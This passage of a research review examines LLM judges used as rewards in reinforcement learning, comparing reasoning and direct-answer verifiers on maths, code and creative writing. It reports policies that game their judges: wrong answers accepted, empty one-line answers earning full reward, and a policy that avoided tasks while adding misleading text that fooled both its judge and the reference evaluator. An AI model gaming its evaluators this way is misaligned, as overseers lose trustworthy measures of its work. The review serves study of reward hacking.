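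The bound that Zhou presents as a falsifiable prediction mostly restates the fact that a pass rate can't exceed 100%. It could fail here only if accuracy fell during training, because the table calculates the ceiling from accuracy before training. The more informative finding is how close the gap came to the ceiling when the policy was often wrong.

A poor judge can still produce a small gap, as the third row shows. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, and the policy solved most of them because it could reason at length. The gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers, but the judge accepted more than half of them. If the policy moved on to problems it usually failed, the same false-positive rate would produce a much larger gap.

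### Selecting programs without training

Zhou also looked for the effect in best-of-N, using programs instead of grade-school maths. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests determined which were correct. The judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20 with one candidate and by 0.588 for the program selected from 16. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

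Much of that growth occurs because the judge is more likely to accept at least one candidate when there are more of them. In a separate audit, this judge accepted about 88% of correct programs and 45% of wrong ones. If every problem were equally hard, choosing at random among accepted programs would raise the success rate from 27% to about 42%. The test results stayed flat instead, which suggests that the model solved most problems either nearly always or nearly never, or that the judge was poor at comparing attempts at the same problem.

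Larger judges reduced the gap but did not close it. On the same programs, Qwen3-8B had a gap of 0.378 with 16 candidates, and Gemma-3-12B had a gap of 0.522. The wording of the instruction had a larger effect on some judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap on identical programs was −0.106 under a strict instruction and 0.722 under a lenient one.

A smaller test on 30 AIME problems gave a gap of 0.348 when Ministral-3-8B chose among 16 of its own answers. This result is less reliable because about a fifth of the answers were cut off before they finished and nearly a third had no readable final answer.

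### How much the judges reasoned

Zhou's GSM8K experiments are doubtful evidence that reasoning verifiers fall for persuasive errors. According to the appendix, the judge had to return a structured record of at most 256 tokens, with fields for an answer score, a reasoning score and an explanation. A judge that fills them in that order gives its scores before it writes any explanation, which makes it much closer to a direct-answer verifier than to a reasoning one.

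This also changes the meaning of the 71.9% figure. The judge's standard prompt already included the instruction to "solve the problem independently", and the recompute prompt repeated it more firmly. The appendix lists no larger token budget for the recompute prompt. If the judge kept the same format, it could not write out a calculation before giving its score. Zhou attributes the failure to the candidate's influence, but this constraint may explain part of it.

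The programming judges are better evidence about reasoning because they could write up to 12,288 tokens. At least some wrote at length, since as many as 12.5% of judgments in the audit hit that limit. Qwen3-8B still accepted 26% of the wrong programs. But these experiments involved no training, and none of Zhou's self-play runs appears to have given the judge room to reason about a candidate before scoring it.

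The policy's handicap also limits the GSM8K result. Zhou made the policy answer in a brief format with its extended reasoning switched off to create many errors on a fixed task. This held it to 21% accuracy on problems that the same model could mostly solve. A developer would more often train a policy on problems that are hard for both the policy and the judge, where the errors may be different.

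Several comparisons also use few examples. The subset of 128 problems contained about 90 wrong answers, so the sampling error on the 71.9% figure is around nine points either way. All the policies had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

The policy did not always learn to exploit the weakness. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate fell slightly, to 60% and 64%. Answers grew longer in the three runs where the pass rate rose, whereas Qwen's accepted wrong answers had grown shorter, so the two policies may have learned different ways to get wrong answers accepted.

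### Justifications that don't expose errors

A policy may write convincing errors even without training against a judge. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studied error verifiability, the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell whether an answer is right. A model judged answers under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the question and the answer, and could reason briefly. In the second, it also saw the justification but had to give its verdict immediately.

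Let $G$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let $c_0$ and $c_j$ be 1 if the first and second verdicts, respectively, are right. The measure is

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}}\;\sum_{c\in\{0,1\}} \mathbb{E}\big[c_j \mid G=g,\; c_0=c\big]$$

This measure averages the accuracy of the second verdict over four groups of answers, defined by whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was right. Weighting the groups equally matters when a model is usually correct. A reader who approves every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time is 90% accurate, but scores only 0.5 on this measure.

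On GSM8K, more accurate models had lower scores, mainly because readers caught fewer of their errors.

| Model | Accuracy | $v_{\text{bal}}$ | Errors caught that the first verdict missed | Errors caught that the first verdict also caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 46.9% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 59.5% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7.3% | 26.3% |
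| Llama 4 Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 22.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 15.7% | 35.5% |

Zhu and colleagues saw a similar change within one model, Tulu 3.1-8B. After preference training, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66% to 82%, while the share of errors caught in the harder group fell from 72% to 60%. They suggest that preference training makes all answers more fluent and removes cues that would reveal the wrong ones.

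Problem difficulty may be a simpler explanation for part of both patterns, since a model that gets the easy problems right makes its remaining errors on hard ones, where any reader would struggle. The strongest models also made few errors on GSM8K, so their figures are less certain. The pattern also has exceptions. On MATH-500, Llama 4 Maverick was more accurate than the small models and had a higher $v_{\text{bal}}$ than any of them.

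Rewriting the justifications in a clearer style did not reliably help readers. On maths problems, it helped to compare a solution with other attempts and rewrite it to point out where they disagreed, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. People seem to have similar trouble with the original justifications. In a small study, 19 students judged answers to 40 competition problems and were right 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one.

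### Are reasoning verifiers especially vulnerable?

The evidence so far comes mostly from judges that did little or no reasoning. Cai's judges returned only a label, Zhu's judges read justifications and gave immediate verdicts, and Zhou's GSM8K judge gave its score first. So persuasive errors can fool more than just reasoning verifiers.

Verifiers that generate no text also accept fluent wrong solutions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems, with scores from process verifiers as the only reward. With one verifier, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%.

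To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so style accounted for 43% of the gain from training. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but the policy solved almost none of the problems, so the verifier was probably also rewarding impressive-looking but incorrect mathematics.

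When trained against the second verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the policy instead learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which received a perfect reward. The reward was the lowest score the verifier gave to any step, and a solution that makes no claims has no wrong step to lower it. Verifiers that only return scores can therefore reward empty answers as well as fluent wrong ones.

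Few experiments use the same judges and candidates to test whether reasoning makes a judge less vulnerable. In Zhu's study of the 40 competition problems, three models judged the same answers and justifications with and without a brief scratchpad. Their accuracy was 90.8% with it and 84.8% without. Cai and colleagues found less benefit. Explanations raised their judges' ratings of wrong answers by roughly as much when the judges reasoned before the verdict as under other rating formats.

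A judge that examines the solution closely can also endorse the mistake. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes a search in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short programs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Each of 12 rounds produced eight programs, and the best two were the starting points for the next round. Half of each program's score came from the judge and half from visible tests.

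One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The winning program merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which do not touch. The judge identified the line responsible, described what it did, and cited it as a reason for full marks.

Opus seems to have shared the misconception. When Gozel asked it to write the program itself, it succeeded in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and when it was the judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The demonstration was small, with four tasks, two of which produced no gap, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. In Zhou's GSM8K result, the judge accepted errors on problems that it could solve, which more room for reasoning might prevent. Opus, however,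 accepted an error that it tended to make itself, and more reasoning of the same kind might only have produced a better defence of it. Even if such errors are scattered across problems, as the content-checking hypothesis predicts, a search that keeps working on one problem the judge misunderstands can still exploit them.

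## Reinforcement learning against reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Few of the judges that accepted fluent wrong solutions could reason before scoring, so it is unclear from those results how a reasoning judge holds up in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning judges from one model family, some to reason before scoring and some to score immediately, and training policies against them for up to 1,200 steps. The policies answered general chatbot requests, such as writing a short essay. These requests have no answer key, so the researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference evaluator.

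### Training the judges

gpt-oss-120b scored chatbot answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models from the Qwen3 family learned to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges, direct-answer verifiers with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned only to output the score. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, learned in two stages. They first imitated about 164,000 of gpt-oss-120b's judgments, including the reasoning that led to each score, a step called distillation. They then practised judging by themselves under GRPO, which rewarded them for agreeing with gpt-oss-120b.

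A single digit makes a coarse reward. If all eight of a policy's answers to a request receive a 7, the policy learns nothing from them under GRPO. The probabilities that a judge gives to the ten possible digits at the point where it writes its score allow a finer reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=0}^{9} s\; p(s \mid x, y, v)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, and $v$ is the judge's chain of thought, which is empty for a non-reasoning judge. If the judge assigns 10% probability to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, the reward is 7.2. A slightly better answer might get 7.4 even though 7 is the most likely digit for both, which gives the policy more to learn from.

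Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how well the judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement between the two sets of scores to the disagreement expected by chance. Multiplied by 100, it is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge from 41.7 to 87.8. The reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 85.9 and 89.3. A developer who went by these figures would have little reason to spend compute on reasoning, and would choose the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge over the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

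### Opposite results in training

The three policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to test requests at intervals during training. Given enough steps, nearly all the policies earned close to the maximum reward of 9 from the judge used to train them, whether or not that judge reasoned.

gpt-oss-120b's scores told the two groups apart. Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge was severely over-optimised by the end of its run. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and let the policy reach a higher peak first, but even the largest didn't prevent it. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original policy, which is meant to stop a policy from drifting too far, didn't prevent it either. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with the largest non-reasoning judge and the Llama policy, and found similar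 over-optimisation each time. Gao and colleagues had also found that such a penalty brought no measurable improvement in the reference evaluator's score.

Policies trained against the two larger reasoning judges kept improving according to gpt-oss-120b, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu, Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy after a long search.

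*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested the effect of judge size using GSM8K, whose answer key provides a check that a policy can't game. The judges were Qwen2.5 models without extra training. They gave their verdicts directly, without seeing a reference answer. The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy that initially solved 33% of the test problems.

| Judge size | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
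|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Wang also recorded how many steps the false-positive rate took to rise halfway from its starting value to 100%. It took about 19 steps with the smallest judge and 26 with the middle one. With the largest, three of the four runs ended before reaching that point. A larger judge from the same family slowed and reduced the exploitation, at least within 150 to 250 steps. But the policy didn't get better at mathematics with any of the three judges.

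The judges may not explain this small policy's lack of improvement, because training it on the answer key brought no detectable gain either. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters is more informative because training on the answer key raised its accuracy by 5.4 percentage points. None of the judges produced an average gain of more than 3.7 points at any stage of training, and 3.7 points is about the size of the sampling error.

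Wang found that a rise in accuracy during such runs can also be misread. The accuracy of answers sampled from the policies during training rose in 11 of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, from 23% to 47% in one case. In the cases Wang checked, most of this rise came from the policy giving its most likely answer more consistently. Accuracy hardly changed when the policy always gave its most likely answer.

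### How the policies earned their scores

Liu, Yu and colleagues read outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that all 100 they read avoided the task and added misleading text that led the judge to treat this avoidance as the correct response. The policy had learned to deceive its own judge, and the deception also worked on gpt-oss-120b, whose scores the experiment treated as the ground truth. The high scores from gpt-oss-120b therefore didn't mean that the policy had become more helpful.

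The researchers had already instructed the judge to check whether an answer was crafted to win a high score and, if so, to treat it as very poor. They added this rule after seeing similar behaviour in preliminary runs. They then rewrote the instructions several times to target the new strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. In the one judgment they reproduce in full, the model goes through the evaluation rules in its chain of thought, concludes that the answer contains nothing adversarial, and gives it a 9. Reasoning did not protect the reference evaluator here, and in its chain of thought it adopted the false premise that the policy had supplied.

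The deception also worked outside the experiment, on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model from 2025, scored 92.4%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2%. On the harder technical requests, the policy scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B.

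This test used a different judge and different requests than the training did, and the judge compared two answers instead of scoring each one separately. However, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that judges from other developers would accept the same outputs. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models.

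If the policies found the strategy only after 700 to 1,000 steps, their earlier, smaller gains may have come from better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues could measure quality independently of language models only by reading outputs, so they couldn't say how much of the early gain was real.

### Errors that the judge and the reference share

Researchers usually detect over-optimisation by looking for a gap between the training judge's score and the reference evaluator's. To see why that failed here, write each score as the true quality of an answer, $q$, plus an error:

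$$J = q + e_J \qquad\qquad R = q + e_R$$

The gap is then

$$J - R = e_J - e_R$$

The gap between the training judge's score and the reference evaluator's score leaves out both the answer's true quality and any error the two share. Suppose an answer deserves a 1. If the training judge gives it a 9 and the reference evaluator gives it a 2, the gap of 7 makes the problem obvious. If both give it a 9, the gap is zero, although each has overrated the answer by 8 points. Non-reasoning judges produced the first pattern, and reasoning judges trained on gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought produced the second.

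In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi similarly write that the reasoning judges "moved the hacking to the gold judge". They list protecting the reference evaluator from exploitation as an open problem. They also recommend that researchers report a trusted reward alongside the training reward, which is good advice when the trusted reward comes from an answer key. But in the runs against the larger reasoning judges, a plot of the two rewards would have made training look successful, because the policies had learned to exploit the gold judge.

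One response is to use several reference evaluators. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from different developers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, each with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria). The policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge decided an answer met. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how many of the judge's newly credited criteria all three reference models rejected.

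When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend, and the rewards from the judge and the panel rose together. The two judges differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it does show that gpt-oss-120b can be a fairly reliable judge in training when it has specific criteria to check. The medical runs lasted about 450 steps, which is short compared with those of Liu, Yu and colleagues. A strategy that takes 700 steps or more to find might not have appeared yet, although steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent.

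Even the stronger judge shared an error with the panel, because both used the same rubrics. Gupta and Joshi report that when strong models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the initial policy's answers to the trained policy's on 78.4% of prompts. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Comparing the judge's scores with the panel's could not reveal what the rubrics left out.

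Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge at all. It measures how likely the policy is to write the same answer with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

The answers $y$ are sampled from the policy $\pi$ when it can see the rubric $C$, and the logarithms are averages per token. As the policy absorbs the rubric, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, $\Delta$ stopped rising at about the same time as the panel's reward, while the training reward kept increasing. A developer can therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training against a weak judge, but not to detect a flaw in the rubric itself.

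### Why the reasoning judges behaved differently

There are two possible explanations for the high scores gpt-oss-120b gave to policies trained against reasoning judges. The judges may have checked answers more carefully, which would have made them harder to exploit in the easier ways. They may also have copied gpt-oss-120b's way of judging so closely that they acquired its weaknesses, so that bad answers they scored highly also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Liu, Yu and colleagues varied the judges in several ways that bear on this question.

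| Judge | Training on the reference evaluator's reasoning | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | None | 87.8 | Over-optimised |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | None | 89.7 | Over-optimised |
| 4B, reasoning | Long chains | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Long chains | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | Medium chains | 86.0 | Better than with short chains, worse than with long |
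| 8B, reasoning | Short chains | 79.9 | More severely over-optimised than with medium chains |
| 4B, reasoning | None | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
| 8B, reasoning | None | 86.0 | Over-optimised |

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b doesn't predict the outcomes in this table. Three judges have almost identical agreement, at 85.9, 86.0 and 86.0, but the policies trained against them range from continued improvement to over-optimisation. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had slightly higher agreement than any reasoning judge, and it still failed. Much larger differences in accuracy may be more informative. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81% or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it.

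The same contrast appeared in a smaller experiment where judges with 8 billion parameters chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. The Llama policy's reward for each answer was the share of the other seven answers in its group that it beat. The non-reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b's choices 90.0% of the time, and the reasoning judge 94.8%. The average reward in a group stays the same however good the policy becomes, so the researchers tracked progress by comparing the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. gpt-oss-120b increasingly favoured the policy trained against the reasoning judge, while the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge was severely over-optimised.

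The successful policy again relied on deceptive outputs, which worked even better on Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores are corrected for style, such as length and formatting. Without the correction, the policy beat the baseline in more than 97% of comparisons on both parts. Seeing a second answer didn't help GPT-4.1 detect the deception. Pairwise judging also made training take about six times as long, since eight answers need only eight separate scores but form 28 pairs.

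gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used it both when learning to judge and when training policies. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 without fine-tuning, but only from 87.8 to 89.7 after fine-tuning, and policies exploited the judge as before. A rubric depends only on the request, whereas a chain of thought also depends on the answer being judged, so the useful part of the reasoning may be how it applies the criteria. This fits both explanations, because seeing the criteria applied could teach a judge either careful checking or gpt-oss-120b's particular mistakes.

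**Length of reasoning.** gpt-oss-120b can reason with low, medium or high effort. Judges with 8 billion parameters that learned from these three settings wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per judgment, respectively. Policies trained against the judge with the shortest chains reached high training rewards sooner and over-optimised more severely. Policies trained against the judge with medium chains did better, especially the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they didn't match those trained against the judge with long chains.

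Chain length had a graded effect, so the protection is unlikely to come merely from writing something before the score. Longer chains give a judge more room to check an answer, but also more of gpt-oss-120b's behaviour to copy. The training data also differed slightly, because the researchers kept short and medium chains only if they led to the same decision as high-effort reasoning. This left 125,000 short examples and 165,000 medium ones.

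**Judge size.** The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, also learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but policies trained against it eventually declined. They still peaked higher and declined less severely than policies trained against the non-reasoning judge of the same size, so reasoning helped the small judge but did not make it robust. The two larger judges may have done better because they could reproduce the reasoning more faithfully.

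Because Qwen3 models can already reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested judges without the distillation stage. They trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding them for matching gpt-oss-120b's scores without showing them its reasoning. Without distillation, agreement with gpt-oss-120b fell from 85.9 to 85.1 for the smaller judge and from 89.3 to 86.0 for the larger one. Policies trained against these judges were over-optimised in much the same way as those trained against non-reasoning judges. When the original Qwen3-4B was used as a reasoning judge without any fine-tuning, the training reward rose quickly but gpt-oss-120b's scores improved only a little.

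Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the main result. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that feedback on the judging process, not only on the final score, may be critical. That may be true, but if judges trained to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning mainly inherited its weaknesses, gpt-oss-120b would also give the resulting policies higher scores. The outputs of the most successful policies favour this explanation, at least for the late surge in scores. A cleaner test would be to train judges on one model's reasoning and have people or an unrelated model evaluate the policies. The advantage should remain if careful checking is the cause.

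The failure of these judges also matters for comparisons with the work of Raychev and colleagues, who found that direct-answer judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did in creative writing. Those reasoning judges had also learned from verdicts alone.

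## When direct-answer judges train better policies

Raychev and colleagues reached their opposite result, that direct-answer judges usually train the better policies, with models that wrote short stories.

### The training loop and the ratings

The stories came from LitBench, a collection of pairs from Reddit in which both stories answer the same prompt and one received more votes. Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs to name the more popular story without reasoning. This model, the reference evaluator, agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its choices.

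The direct-answer judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the right verdict. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, which rewarded any chain of thought that ended in the right verdict. The researchers also gave the reasoning judges a bonus for reaching the same verdict when the two stories swapped places. The bonus had almost no effect because it doubled the reward of every correct chain in a group, which also doubled the standard deviation that GRPO divides rewards by.

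At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the reference evaluator more often than the direct-answer judge did. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%.

Each judge then trained policies by online DPO. At every step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the training program dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. For a remaining pair, with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, the loss is

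$$\ell = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. $\Delta$ measures how much further the policy has moved towards the winner than towards the loser. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model before the loss levels off.

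Every ten steps, the researchers saved stories for a fixed set of prompts, and the reference evaluator compared stories from different snapshots. They summarised its verdicts as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two snapshots have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the first should win a comparison with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A snapshot rated 100 points above another beats it about 64% of the time. A rating is meaningful only relative to those of other snapshots rated by the same evaluator in the same set of comparisons.

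### Higher peaks and smaller declines

The table shows how far the best snapshot trained by a direct-answer judge was ahead of the best one trained by a reasoning judge of the same size.

| Policy | Judge | Lead in peak Elo (95% interval) | Win rate the lead implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
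| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Policies trained with the direct-answer judge were ahead in seven of the eight settings, and the average lead was 126 points. Averaging each run's five best snapshots, which depends less on a single lucky one, gave the same seven wins and an average lead of 107. The interval for the lead excludes zero in five settings. The intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons, and each setting had only one training run per kind of judge, so they don't measure how much a repeat run would differ.

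Policies trained by reasoning judges also declined more after their peak, losing 130 points on average by the end of training (about step 460), compared with 60 for policies trained by direct-answer judges. Over-optimisation is clear in one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the reference evaluator fell from 803 to 501.

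Larger policies peaked sooner with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. With the direct-answer judge, the largest policy kept improving until step 450. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but they did not identify those weaknesses.

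Direct answers had an advantage only after the judges were trained. With the original 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the peak was higher with reasoning (542) than without it (476). Training the judges on the reference evaluator's verdicts raised both peaks, to 803 with reasoning and 961 without it.

### Accuracy and value as a reward

Raychev and colleagues also saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The version saved after 250 steps, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than the final version. The researchers report no repeat runs, so a difference between two neighbouring versions could be chance. But the result fits the larger pattern, in which more accurate judges often train worse policies.

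The DPO loss shows how this can happen. If a judge mislabels a pair, the gradient changes by $\beta\nabla\Delta$. Suppose that a judge errs with probability $e$ on every pair, whatever the stories contain. At the start of training, when $\Delta = 0$, the expected gradient is

$$-\beta\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}-e\Big)\nabla\Delta$$

This gradient points in the same direction as the gradient from a perfect judge, at $1-2e$ of its strength. The gradient would have 65% of full strength with a judge that is 82.3% accurate, and 58% with one that is 79.2% accurate. If errors were scattered at random, the more accurate judge would train the better policy.

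Errors that favour one kind of story, however, push the policy the same way each time, so that kind of story becomes common. Accuracy on Reddit stories then no longer predicts how well the judge will work in training, much as static accuracy failed to predict exploitation by empty answers in mathematics.

Earlier work on reward models had found the same gap. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best language models were trained with moderately accurate reward models, and synthetic experiments in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) indicated that accuracy alone can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark predicted best-of-N results well, but that reinforcement learning results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same line of models.

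Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified another cause, which applies even to a judge that makes no mistakes. A judge can rank every answer correctly but give them all nearly the same score, which leaves the policy with little to learn from. They proved that the time $t$ a policy needs to improve by a given amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\,\big(\text{average variance of the rewards}\big)^{-1/3}$$

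where the variance is over the original policy's answers to a prompt, and $c$ depends on the policy and the size of the improvement. If one judge's scores are a tenth as far apart as another's, their variance is a hundredth as large and this minimum time is about 4.6 times as long.

An experiment with rubrics fits this result. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess medical and scientific answers against each criterion in a rubric, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, ratings were less accurate than verdicts in all four settings where the researchers measured accuracy, but ratings trained better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings produced fewer ties within each group of answers, so the policy could learn from more groups.

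Differences in score spread can't explain the creative writing results, though, because DPO uses only which story won. The nearest equivalent is the number of pairs left after discarding those where the judge's verdict changes when the stories swap places. Raychev and colleagues do not compare this number between the two kinds of judge.

Accuracy matters when judges differ enough and the task has definite criteria. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares four sources of reward for training an agent to operate a phone. The agent's best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with a rule-based checker (94.6% accurate), 45.4% with a GPT-5-mini judge (92.2% accurate), and 42.6% and 39.9% with two judges that were each 88.8% accurate. Of these last two, the judge that led to 42.6% had higher precision (93.7% against 80.2%), so it rewarded fewer failures. But the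 policies trained with those two judges tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

The more accurate judge also trained the better policy in a rare test of a discriminative verifier in the strict sense. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) froze a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained only a linear layer on top of it to predict GPT-4o's rubric verdicts. Its macro-F1 score (an average over the two verdicts) for agreement with GPT-4o was 0.835, against 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts. Using the smaller judge as a reward raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With the larger judge, the score reached 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long. But the larger judge was not trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, so the result is stronger evidence for training a judge for the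 task than for using scalar outputs.

### How much depends on the reference evaluator

All the Elo ratings in the creative-writing results come from one reference evaluator, a model trained on votes on human-written stories. Its 79% agreement with those votes doesn't show that it can judge what a policy writes after hundreds of updates. The researchers also used the same 1,000 pairs to test the reference evaluator and the smaller judges and to supply prompts for rating the policies, so these measurements aren't independent.

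Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, to compare the best stories from each kind of training on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policy trained by the direct-answer judge won 17 of 40 comparisons in the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges. Its overall win rate was 52.5% (42 of 80), with an interval from 42% to 63%, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

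The audit is inconclusive about which policy writes better, but it casts some doubt on the size of the lead. If Qwen3-235B had shared the reference evaluator's preferences, the leads of 135 and 269 points would imply about 60 wins, more than the audit found. Part of the shortfall may come from choosing each run's highest-rated snapshot, which favours lucky ones. Qwen3-235B also used a more detailed list of criteria, which may have contributed. The audit had no human readers, and both evaluators belong to the Qwen3 family and answered without reasoning.

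Repetition in the stories is another reason for caution. In the setting with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the direct-answer run's best snapshot had the same opening line. Stories from the reasoning run repeated lines less often. A judge that compares two stories written for one prompt can hardly penalise this, because both stories may open the same way and the line may be good. Only someone who reads many stories, as an ordinary user of the model would, can notice the repetition.

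### Why the two experiments disagree

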